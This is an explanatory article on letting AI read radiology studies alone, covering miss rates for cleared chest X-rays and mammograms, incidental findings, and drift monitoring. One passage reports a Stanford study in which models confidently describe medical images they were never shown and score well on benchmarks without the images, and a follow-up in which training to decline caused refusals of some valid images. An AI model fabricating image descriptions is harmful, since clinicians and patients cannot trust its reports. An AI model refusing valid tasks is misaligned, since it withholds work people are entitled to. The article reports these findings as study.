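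Kottler also wants hospitals to monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the AI and to speak to one who accepts 99 results in 100 from an AI that is only 95% accurate. She must be missing errors, since she can have corrected at most one in five of the AI's mistakes. But a radiologist who agrees with the AI 95% of the time could still be overruling the wrong readings. If she overturned 5% of them at random, the error rate would nearly double, from 5% to 9.5%. A hospital therefore has to find out who was right in the disagreements. That takes a long time with a good AI, because one that errs on 1% of studies makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 for a reviewer to catch.

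Kottler also proposes that AI show its confidence instead of a bare yes or no. This can't be the whole solution, because radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment already saw probabilities, and the uncertain ones made their readings worse. Having the radiologist read first isn't enough either. Some radiologists in that experiment gave their own opinion on each film before they saw the AI's, and the estimates of neglect come partly from them.

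Taking the final decision away from the reviewing radiologist may work better. She could record her estimate without seeing the AI's, and a formula could then combine the two, as the researchers did to reach an AUC of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might skew their estimates to get the result they want. The arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with the professional societies' position, because a physician would look at every study but could not overrule the result.

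A hospital could instead require a second radiologist to agree before anyone overrules the AI, similar to the arbitration that screening programmes already use. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of studies, and each radiologist corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct readings. In 1,000 studies, a single reviewer would correct 4 errors and add about 30. If two radiologists had to agree, and judged independently, they would correct 1.6 errors and add about 0.9. The first radiologist would still have to read all 1,000 studies for a net reduction of about 0.7 errors.

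## How much disease AI-only clearing of normal studies would miss

Leiden University Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital, began working in 2018 with Oxipit, the company that makes ChestLink. They first tried software that wrote whole chest X-ray reports, but it couldn't account well enough for the patient's circumstances. According to a case study from Oxipit, they then gave the software the simpler task of separating normal films from abnormal ones. About half of Leiden's chest X-rays are normal, and a radiologist or trainee had been spending three to four minutes on each film.

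Normal studies are the obvious place to start AI-only reading because their reports are simple and there are so many of them. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The danger is that nobody looks at a film the AI wrongly clears.

### What counts as normal

Few elderly people have a chest X-ray with no visible abnormalities. A man of 75 may have a calcified aorta, a worn spine and wires in his breastbone from an old heart operation, none of which needs treatment. Stable disease is harder to classify. Scarring that hasn't changed for ten years may be normal for him, but nobody can tell from a single X-ray whether it has changed.

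A Dutch study shows how much the definition matters. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran software from the company Lunit on 1,670 films that two hospitals had taken in October 2016. Three chest radiologists graded the same films. The table gives their grades for the films that the AI would have cleared at a cautious operating point and at the one the manufacturer recommends:

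| Radiologists' grade | Cleared at cautious point | Cleared at manufacturer's point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant, such as breastbone wires | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant, such as an enlarged heart | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent, such as a shadow suggesting pneumonia | 4 | 28 |
| Critical, such as a collapsed lung | 0 | 0 |
| All cleared films | 314 | 753 |

With the same AI at its cautious setting, the miss rate among cleared films was 19% counting any abnormality, 4.8% counting only relevant ones, and 1.3% counting only urgent ones.

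All three radiologists agreed on only one of the four urgent findings, a mass at the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. Another was a lymph node that earlier scans had already shown to be harmless. The AI therefore made one undisputed serious miss in 314 cleared films, possibly because it was not built to look for a mass in that spot. At the manufacturer's operating point, it would have cleared 439 more films, but 24 of those, or about 1 in 18, had urgent findings. The manufacturer had chosen that point for detecting abnormalities, not for certifying films as normal.

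### Thirty missed films in 10,000

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal, and its AI has a sensitivity of 99%. The AI will clear 30 abnormal films. How many normal films it clears depends on its specificity, which ranged from 28% to 67% in the studies that Nash and colleagues cite:

| | Specificity 28% | Specificity 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films cleared | 1,960 | 4,690 |
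| Abnormal films cleared | 30 | 30 |
| All cleared films | 1,990 | 4,720 |
| Miss rate among cleared films | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Both AIs miss disease in 30 people. Among the films it clears, the AI with the higher specificity has less than half the miss rate of the other, but only because it also clears 2,730 more normal films. Clearing those extra films benefits the hospital but doesn't help the people whose disease was missed.

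Researchers can report the same 30 missed films as 1% of abnormal films, 0.3% of all films, or 1.5% of the films the AI cleared. Published studies use all three measures, and the share of all films always sounds the most reassuring because it is the smallest.

A radiologist would also have missed the abnormality in some of the 30 patients. If she would have spotted it in 20 of them, AI-only clearing adds 20 missed diagnoses.

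### Chest X-rays in four Danish hospitals

The best-known test of ChestLink, reported in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), used films of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, all from January 2020. The median age was 69, and three chest radiologists found something abnormal on 72% of the films, counting even unimportant changes. ChestLink cleared 130 films, 10 of which were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

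The AI's sensitivity was 99.1%, but 1 in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal, because so many of the patients had abnormal films.

The hospitals' own radiologists seem to have done much worse. Their reports treated 299 of 1,078 abnormal films as normal, including 39 of 597 with critical findings. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the reports, since a radiologist may see a trivial change and leave it out on purpose, but that is a weak explanation for omitting a critical finding.

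But ChestLink's better sensitivity would not by itself have helped those 39 patients, because a radiologist reads the films the AI flags and may miss the same finding again. Unless the flag makes her look more carefully, letting the AI clear films can only add to a hospital's missed diagnoses. In this group it would have added at most 10, one of them critical, and left radiologists with 8.5% fewer films to read. ChestLink did better with outpatients, where it could have correctly reported 11.6% of films as normal, according to RSNA (2023).

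The same group then tested a different commercial product on 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals, in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). This time a film with only minor, predefined findings counted as unremarkable, and the AI was allowed to clear it. The researchers tried three operating points. The numbers of missed films in the table are worked out from the sensitivities:

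| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared | Miss rate among cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable films and adds about 11 misses, or 15 films for each added miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses, or fewer than four films for each. Leiden has been studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let ChestLink clear many more studies. The Danish figures suggest that a small reduction might be worth considering, but the number of films cleared per added miss falls quickly as sensitivity drops.

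The results at these operating points are also somewhat better than a hospital could expect. The researchers chose the points using the same films on which they measured the results, but a hospital has to choose its operating point before it sees the patients.

### How serious the missed findings are

To compare the severity of mistakes, Plesner's group set the AI to miss 158 remarkable films, the same number the radiologists had missed in their reports. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had made it. He graded a finding as critical if he would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked that someone had already acted on it, or insisted on follow-up imaging. He graded it as clinically significant if he would expect some action, and insignificant if he would mention it but expect none.

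The AI missed more critical findings than the radiologists did (27 against 14) and slightly more significant ones (51 against 44), but fewer insignificant ones. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Louis Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting a film in light of the patient's situation, which the AI does not do. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray will look hardest for whatever would matter most.

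So the AI needed a higher sensitivity than the radiologists, 95.4% compared with 87.2%, to miss as few critical findings. Plesner concluded that AI could report more than 20% of the hospitals' chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than at present. That is true when the AI is compared with the radiologists, but, as with ChestLink, it doesn't follow for the whole hospital, because radiologists would still make mistakes on the rest.

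In individual films, the AI and the radiologist sometimes missed the same abnormality and sometimes different ones. Both missed a faint, fresh rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, so AI-only reading would have left her no worse off. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Her radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan, but the AI would have cleared her film at 98.0% sensitivity, though not at 99.0%. The radiologist missed enlarged lymph nodes in a 30-year-old woman, while the AI flagged her film at every operating point.

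### Why the biggest studies look safest

Much larger studies report far lower miss rates. The January 2026 review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8%. The team, from Moscow's health department, judged such AI ready for clinical practice but rated the certainty of the evidence as low, because five of the studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

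An AI can miss a large share of abnormal films even when very few of the films it clears are abnormal. In one study in the review, from India, an AI cleared 99.8% of about a million films, and only 1 in 1,000 of the cleared films was abnormal. But by the reviewers' reconstruction, the full set contained only 3,033 abnormal films, and the AI missed 1,011 of them, or a third.

The review relies heavily on a study by some of its own authors, covering 575,549 films from preventive check-ups in Moscow. The AI cleared 54.8% of them. Vasilev, who led the study, reports clinically significant errors in 0.05% of all films, or about 290 people, which is 1 in 1,100 of those cleared. That rate is impressive if it is right, but the review also reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, which is hard to believe. It classes 45% of people at a routine check-up as abnormal, while studies it cites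 elsewhere put the figure at 1% to 20%. The researchers may have counted as abnormal nearly everything the AI flagged.

The review's average of 42.3% of films cleared is also unreliable. It uses 28% for the Danish ChestLink study and 53% for the Dutch study, but those are the percentages of normal films that the AI cleared. The AI cleared 8.5% of all films in the Danish study and 18.8% in the Dutch one. A British hospital whose patients resemble the Danish ones should not expect AI to clear two-fifths of its chest X-rays.

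### A year of films at five British hospitals

The most useful recent evidence comes from a silent trial, in which the AI reads patients' films as they arrive but nobody acts on its results. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran for a year at five NHS hospital sites with software from the company Annalise. The software read 63,083 films and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal.

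The radiologists' reports disagreed with the AI on about 750 of those. In 412 cases, the cause was an error in the program that sorted the reports into normal and abnormal. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 in which the AI had missed something clinically significant, most of them subtle or hidden behind other structures. These misses were 0.05% of all films, which is the trial's headline rate, but 0.25%, or 1 in 400, of the films that the AI would have cleared.

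This design answers the practical question better than the Danish studies do, because each of the 31 patients had a finding that the existing report mentioned and AI-only reading would have missed. The count excludes disease that both the AI and the report missed, but AI-only reading would have left those patients no worse off. If radiologists had left the 12,422 films unread, the five sites would have missed an average of about six significant findings each per year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the findings were. A delayed diagnosis of lung cancer can be fatal, but many other missed findings would be discovered when the patient returned with the same symptoms.

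Other studies of patients outside hospital wards give similar results. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* covered 14,057 outpatient films, 70.7% of which showed no disease that needed action. The AI correctly cleared 20.6% of all films. It missed significant findings in 0.06% of all films, or roughly 1 in 350 of those it cleared, and missed no critical ones.

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) looked at patients referred by their family doctors. The AI again cleared 20% of films, or about 935. It was wrong about 36 of them, roughly 1 in 26, but the radiologists who audited the errors considered none clinically significant. That sample is too small to rule out significant misses. If they truly occurred in 1 in 400 cleared films, researchers would still have about a one in ten chance of seeing none.

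### What radiologists miss on films they report

Radiologists also omit significant findings from their reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to recheck 25,104 films that radiologists had already reported at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The AI disagreed with 5,289 reports. An outside radiologist reviewed these in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 films whose reports had omitted clinically relevant findings. That is about 19 per 10,000 films, compared with the 5 per 10,000 that AI-only clearing would have missed in the British trial.

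The comparison is rough because the definitions and patients differed, but it suggests that a hospital could have AI clear its most normal-looking films, spend a little of the saved time rechecking the rest, and miss less disease than before. Leiden already uses a second Oxipit product to recheck reports, and it has caught an overlooked lung nodule and some subtle fractures.

This doesn't quite justify AI-only clearing, because a hospital that rechecked its reports without clearing any films would miss even less disease. Clearing helps only if the hospital can't otherwise find time to recheck. Most hospitals probably could, since the outside radiologist needed just five hours for more than 25,000 films.

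### ChestLink since its certificate

Oxipit's ChestLink received its European certificate for autonomous use in 2022, and the Swedish imaging company Sectra finished buying Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends AI-only reporting for departments that already run ChestLink semi-autonomously.

In a case study, Oxipit reports that a hospital in Leiden tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films and found that it could clear 15% to 20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. At the time of publication, a physician there still had to validate each result for legal reasons, so the study doesn't show what happens to patients when nobody checks the films ChestLink clears.

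The results from other places also come from films that radiologists had reported. At University Hospital Birmingham, ChestLink cleared 9,821 of 37,048 normal films (26.5%), according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. That was about 12% of all 82,761 films in the evaluation. In a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care films, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, according to Oxipit. Schalekamp and colleagues object that experts in the Finnish study reviewed only the films on which the AI and the original report disagreed. If both had missed a tumour, the study would have counted the film as a correct clearance, so the true sensitivity was probably lower. The objection matters less for a hospital that only wants to know how much disease the AI would miss that its present reports catch.

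### Vara's certificate and the PRAIM study

Breast screening has an AI-only certificate but even less direct evidence. Vara's certificate of September 2026 applies only to organised screening (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*), so the software may not clear the mammogram of a woman who comes in with a lump. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. Vara's monitoring system is supposed to return a site to full radiologist reading if its results move outside set limits. No screening programme has to adopt AI-only clearing, and Vara doesn't expect any to switch immediately.

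Vara's main published evidence is PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists read the mammograms of 260,739 women with AI support and the rest without it. With the AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

This is strong support for assisted reading, although the 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. But PRAIM did not test AI-only clearing, which the certificate allows. The AI helped radiologists find more cancers on mammograms they were reading. A programme that adopts AI-only clearing needs to know how many cancers are on the mammograms radiologists would stop reading, and the higher detection rate with AI support does not measure that.

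The Vara-funded simulation by Leibig and colleagues is closer to the certified use. A certification body, which Vara has not named, reviewed the company's application and may have seen better evidence than Vara has published.

### Three cancers in 10,000

The prospective study in *Nature Medicine* described earlier comes closest to a trial of leaving low-risk mammograms unread. But its higher detection rate alone isn't enough to determine how many cancers were in the two-thirds of mammograms that radiologists didn't read.

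In a Norwegian study, researchers ran a commercial AI on 30,724 past screening examinations that used tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that produces a layered image of the breast. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that if radiologists had read only the examinations the AI classified as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

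That helps in assessing David Lubarsky's claim, made in New York, that a negative result from his hospitals' AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women who are not at high risk. It isn't clear which study, if any, the figure comes from. Suppose the Norwegian AI cleared 70% of women in a programme that finds 9 cancers per 1,000, as England's does. Of 10,000 women, 90 would have a cancer that screening could find, and two or three of those 90 would be among the 7,000 women the AI cleared. That is about 3.5 per 10,000 cleared women, so Lubarsky's figure is plausible if it refers to cancers that a radiologist would otherwise have found.

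The figure of 3 in 10,000 is much less plausible as a count of every cancer in women with a negative result. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 18 women in 10,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings after ordinary double reading. Some of those cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram, so no reader could have found them. Low-risk women would have fewer such cancers, and American women often have mammograms every year, which leaves less time for a cancer to appear. Even so, a hospital that claims only 3 should explain how it followed the women up.

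England's breast screening programme found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25. Missing 2.7% of them would affect about 520 women a year, some of whom would wait three years for their next mammogram. Radiologists and radiographers would do about three million fewer readings, or nearly 6,000 for each cancer missed. If the programme also used AI to help people read the remaining mammograms, it might find more cancers overall than it does now. In the MASAI trial, AI support increased detection by about 14 cancers per 10,000 women, compared with the two or three that clearing would miss, although some of those extra cancers may have been on mammograms that the AI would have cleared.

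The loss would be hard to measure in an ordinary randomised trial. If clearing raised the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings from the usual 18 to 20.4 per 10,000 women, a trial would need roughly half a million women in each group to detect the difference reliably. MASAI had about 106,000 women in total. Repeating the British silent trial with mammograms would be more practical. Radiologists would read every mammogram without knowing the AI's result, and researchers would count the cancers the radiologists found on mammograms the AI would have cleared.

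## Findings the AI was not built to look for

*Whorls in the Lung* (Suresh Babu and Nazir, 2025) describes a 75-year-old woman who had an X-ray of her painful left shoulder in March 2024. The film also showed part of her chest, including a 16 mm nodule in the lung. She had never smoked and had no cough or breathlessness, so nobody was looking for a tumour. If only a fracture-detection AI had read the film and her bones were intact, it would have correctly reported no fracture, and she would have gone home without anyone knowing about the nodule.

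An AI built to detect fractures can have perfect sensitivity and specificity for them and still miss every lung tumour visible on a shoulder X-ray. If a patient has a tumour but no fracture, and the AI reports no fracture, an accuracy study would count her film as a correct negative. The American radiology societies raised this problem of secondary findings in their 2020 letter to the FDA.

Accuracy studies often leave out findings the AI was not built to look for, but *Diagnostic Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Software* (Díaz Moreno, Cano Alonso and colleagues, 2025) includes them. At a hospital in Madrid, the researchers ran 792 emergency bone X-rays through software built to detect fractures, dislocations and fluid in the elbow. The software found 95.8% of the fractures, while a first-year trainee radiologist found 90.6%. A senior radiologist also saw arthritis on about 20%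 of the X-rays and an abnormal spot in the bone on about 15 of them. Nearly all of these spots were harmless, but one patient's thigh bone had broken where lung cancer had spread to it. The AI may have marked the break, but it had no way to report the cancer.

Accuracy figures can also omit rare findings for statistical reasons. In *CXR-LLaVA*, Lee, Youn and colleagues (2025) left fractures and lung lesions out of their main accuracy figures for a report-writing AI because their test films had too few clear examples for a balanced analysis.

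In January 2025, NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and devices, assessed five fracture products and provisionally allowed four in urgent care. Only two of the five also look for lung nodules, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). The Royal Osteoporosis Society asked whether the software could detect tumours. NICE replied in its *Draft Guidance themed comments* that this was outside the assessment, but it did ask for research on whether staff who use the software overlook other conditions. NICE judged the clinical risk to be low partly because a radiologist or reporting radiographer still writes the definitive report. AI-only reading would remove that report, which is where someone would mention a nodule.

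### How common incidental findings are

An incidental finding is unrelated to the reason for the examination, but the AI may still be built to detect it. *Incidentally found resectable lung cancer with the usage of artificial intelligence* reports that 13 of 75 patients who had lung cancer surgery at one hospital had originally had a chest X-ray for another reason, such as high blood pressure or an upcoming gallbladder operation. The doctors did not expect these cancers, but the hospital's AI was built to score nodules. The objection to AI-only reading is strongest for findings that neither the doctor nor the developer anticipated.

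O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, pooled published rates for several kinds of scan but found no review that covered any X-ray examination, so mammograms and chest X-rays have no pooled figure. The nearest substitute is *Incidental extraspinal imaging findings on adult EOS full body radiographs*, a study of full-body X-rays. The abdominal CT figures in the table come from *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study at one Saudi hospital.

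| Examination | With an incidental finding | How many mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram | No pooled figure | No pooled figure |
| Chest X-ray | No pooled figure | No pooled figure |
| Full-body X-ray | 60% | Radiologists advised further tests for 4.8%; 0.8% had a significant finding |
| Chest CT | 45% | 28% of findings needed investigation; 0.6% were cancer |
| Emergency abdominal CT | About 20% | Doctors referred a third of these patients |

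Rates of incidental findings depend heavily on what researchers count. For brain MRI, *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* reports a rate about one-tenth of that found by O'Sullivan's group, mainly because it counts only findings that might be serious.

The chance that an unexpected finding is cancer also depends on the organ. In the pooled data, 42% of unexpected breast findings were cancer, but almost none of those in the adrenal glands were. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* (Hui, Policeni and colleagues, 2026) reports breast findings on 14.3% of chest CTs in women aged 40 and over. Radiologists recommended breast imaging for only 54 of the 1,540 patients with such findings. Twenty-one had the imaging, and four of them had cancer.

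### Findings that nobody acts on

Radiologists also overlook things they are not expecting. *Delayed diagnosis of lung cancer after missed vertebral metastasis on CT* (Hawkesford and Kalogrianitis, 2015) describes a 71-year-old man with severe hip pain. A CT scan showed lung cancer that had spread to his spine and pelvis. Another CT five months earlier had shown a deposit in his spine, but the radiologist had missed it.

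Even when a radiologist reports an incidental finding, the patient's doctors often do nothing about it. In *Incidental extraspinal imaging findings on adult EOS full body radiographs*, radiologists advised further tests for 24 findings, but patients' records showed a follow-up for only 14 of them. *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department*, a review, cites a study of 480 patients in which only 27% of discharge summaries mentioned the incidental finding or any plan to deal with it. Doctors referred only about half of the suspected cancers.

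Hospitals can improve on this. In *The FIND Program*, a Michigan hospital raised from 75% to 96% the share of incidental findings for which the report recommended follow-up. But for now, a fair estimate of what AI-only reading would lose must exclude findings that would have made no difference even if a radiologist had reported them.

### When it may be better not to look

The woman with the shoulder X-ray then had CT and PET-CT scans, a needle biopsy, a brain MRI and, in September, an operation to remove part of her lung. The nodule turned out to be a meningioma, a usually benign tumour that normally grows in the membranes around the brain. If an AI had cleared her film, she might have avoided all of this and come to no harm. But the PET-CT had suggested cancer, and her doctors could not have ruled it out without taking tissue.

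Kwee, Yakar and colleagues (2023), in *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora’s box closed?*, argue that most incidental findings lead to care of little value, some of it harmful. The radiologists, from Groningen in the Netherlands, describe a 72-year-old woman whose chest CT showed an unexplained spot in the liver. She had two rounds of tissue sampling, a nuclear medicine scan and five MRI scans, and after three years her doctors concluded that the spot was benign. They point out that a doctor who orders a blood test asks for particular measurements, not everything a laboratory could find in the sample. They propose that AI black out the irrelevant organs before the radiologist opens a scan, with the full version kept in the archive.

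Their examples all ended harmlessly, so they can't show how often the search is worthwhile. The chest CT figures allow a rough estimate. Of 1,000 people scanned, about 450 would have an incidental finding, around 126 would need investigation and about three would have cancer. If doctors followed up about half of the 126, as in the studies above, an AI that ignored all incidental findings would spare roughly 60 people further tests and miss one or two cancers. Some of those cancers would never have caused trouble, but the estimate also leaves out other serious findings, such as aneurysms. Many people would accept 60 investigations to find one or two cancers, and Kwee and colleagues concede that most patients want radiologists to look for everything.

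Deciding not to look for a finding is different from being unable to detect it. Many radiologists in Groningen deliberately leave thyroid nodules out of CT reports because treating low-risk thyroid cancer can do more harm than good. Under the blackout proposal, doctors would decide which organs were relevant to each patient, and would keep the lungs visible in someone with suspected appendicitis because pneumonia can cause similar symptoms. By contrast, a fracture detector doesn't flag a lung nodule only because its developers trained it to find fractures. A hospital that wants fewer incidental findings can write a rule about which ones to report, and that rule would work equally well for radiologists and AI.

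### Software that covers more findings

The obvious technical solution is to build broader software. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that Lunit's chest X-ray product detects ten findings, none of them in the bones. Newer products cover more. *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026) reports an American clearance for software that covers the lungs, heart, bones and centre of the chest. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a September clearance that was among the first for chest X-ray software using a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

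ChestEye, from the company behind ChestLink, looks for 75 conditions that are supposed to cover 90% of diagnoses. Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, compared it with a radiologist's reports on 278 chest X-rays from a Catalan primary care centre. The reports contained 63 findings that were not on the software's list, about a quarter of the total. Most were long-standing or minor, such as thickened airway walls and scarring, so this gap is less alarming than it sounds. A bigger weakness was that ChestEye missed most cases of some conditions it did cover. It identified only 1 of 14 enlarged aortas and 2 of 20 cases of emphysema, which shows that a product can't be assumed to detect a finding just because it is listed. The films date from 2022, and the software has probably improved since.

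CT is much harder to cover. An Aidoc product flags 14 findings on abdominal scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026). A competing product flags seven, including a blocked bowel and an inflamed gallbladder, but AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* lists no tumour among them. Both products move urgent scans up the worklist and leave the rest of the search to a radiologist. Seth, a radiologist at a company that sells AI to radiologists, notes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that a complex scan requires assessing dozens of organ systems.

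Software that checks for many conditions could also produce too many findings. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a product that combines ten programs to examine CT scans for signs of disease that nobody asked about, including calcium in the coronary arteries and changes in the liver. More than 19 million chest CTs are done in the United States each year, so even a low rate of false alarms would lead to many unnecessary tests.

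### A second AI that flags anything unusual

A hospital could instead add a program that learns what ordinary films look like and flags any that differ. In principle, it could catch a tumour that no developer had put on a list. But unusual features are often harmless. On the Madrid films, about 20% of patients had arthritis and 13% had a variation in their anatomy, such as an extra small bone. A program that flagged all of these would send up to a third of the films back to a radiologist.

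*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* is the closest test of a second AI. The software compared its own findings with radiologists' reports, and an outside radiologist had to review about 113 disagreements for every relevant omission. Many of the disagreements were false alarms caused by brief wording, such as "known extensive disease" in place of a list of abnormalities. Most were quick to dismiss, so the low yield was tolerable. But this method needs a radiologist's report, which an AI-only service would not have.

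### Models that write the whole report

General image-and-language models look like the most complete answer, because they can describe anything on a film. At Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, drafts from such a model made reporting on X-rays 15.5% more efficient without reducing accuracy, according to Physics World. Radiologists still reviewed the images, so the result doesn't show whether the drafts alone were complete.

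Lee's group tested that more directly. Three radiologists judged reports on 50 chest X-rays without being told which were the AI's, and accepted 72.7% of the AI's reports and 84.0% of the human ones. The test was small and the model is now old. Palmer's *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026) reports that the FDA gave two newer report-writing systems its breakthrough designation in June 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another designation in November. The designation speeds up the agency's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product. Aidoc's system leaves final approval of each report to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

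A more basic worry is that such models may not be describing the image at all. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford asked leading models questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of medical image, again without providing the image. It often reported a disease, sometimes one that would need emergency treatment, but "normal" was also among its most common answers.

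This also undermines benchmark scores as evidence that the models can read scans. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it learned which answers tend to go with which questions. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model and beat radiologists by more than 10%.

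The danger with incidental findings is that a model could write "the bones are normal" only because most chest X-ray reports contain a similar sentence. The statement would usually be right, and a doctor reading the report could not tell whether the model had used the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since a model that gives much the same answers either way is not using it. A hospital could apply the same test to each part of the report, for example by checking whether the sentence about bones changes when a film shows a bone tumour.

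The models in the Stanford study have since been replaced, and some of the problem is fixable. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images but also made them refuse some questions about valid images. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that were not the images the questions were about. Ordinary software can detect a blank file, but a chest X-ray filed under another patient's name is harder to catch.

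### Where the objection is strong

The objection is weak for screening mammograms, because the image shows little beyond the breast and part of the armpit, and the AI looks for cancer, which is the reason for the examination. It is also fairly weak for X-rays of hands, wrists, feet and ankles, which made up about half of the Madrid films, although these occasionally show a bone tumour. It is much stronger for shoulder X-rays, which also show part of the lung. To use AI-only reading for these, a hospital would need software tested on the visible part of the lung as well as on the bones.

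For chest X-rays, how much a hospital knows about the AI's incidental misses depends on how researchers tested it. The British silent trial compared the AI with radiologists' full reports, so its count of significant misses should already include incidental findings that the radiologists had mentioned. A hospital that trusts that result has no reason to add an allowance for them. If a manufacturer has tested its product only on a list of ten conditions, the hospital knows almost nothing about how well it detects anything else.

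The objection is strongest for CT. *Natural language processing of radiology reports* cites a study of 589 emergency chest scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs. The scans showed clots in 55 patients and incidental findings that needed follow-up in 141. An AI that looked only for clots could have identified every clot correctly and still left most of the findings that needed attention unreported.

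## How a decline in the AI would be noticed when no one reads the studies

Published miss rates describe an AI as it was when researchers tested it. A hospital that adopts AI-only reading may use the same product for years, and the product's accuracy can change over that time, which is known as drift. The manufacturer may update the software. The hospital may buy a new scanner, change how it takes X-rays or start to receive patients from different clinics, and even an unchanged AI may do worse on the new images.

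*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a case from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI on past mammograms from several machines, four of which had a software upgrade at different times. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% after it. The AI was the same throughout, and the human readers' recall rate barely changed. The jump followed each machine's upgrade date, so the upgrade was almost certainly the cause. The manufacturer had to set a separate threshold for mammograms from the upgraded machines.

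In Scotland, the upgrade raised the AI's scores. If the AI had been used to clear normal mammograms, it would have cleared fewer women, and radiologists would soon have complained about the extra work. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the AI would clear more women, including some with cancer, and radiologists would notice only that they had fewer mammograms to read.

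An update to the AI itself can have effects just as large. When a hospital received a new version of software that measures lung nodules on CT, staff compared both versions' results on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured nodule size differed enough to change the follow-up.

### Comparing the AI with radiologists' reports

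Hospitals usually look for drift by comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports. Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, does this nationally. The College's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains the procedure, using software that looks for bleeding in the brain as an example.

For each scan, the hospital sends the registry the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, technical details of the scan and some facts about the patient, with identifying information removed. A large language model then answers a question about the report, such as whether the radiologist found a haemorrhage, and the registry checks whether this answer matches the AI's result. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), the hospital can see each month how often the two agreed, alongside the national rate for the same software and its margin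 of error. If disagreements increase, staff can trace the scans in their own system and look for the cause.

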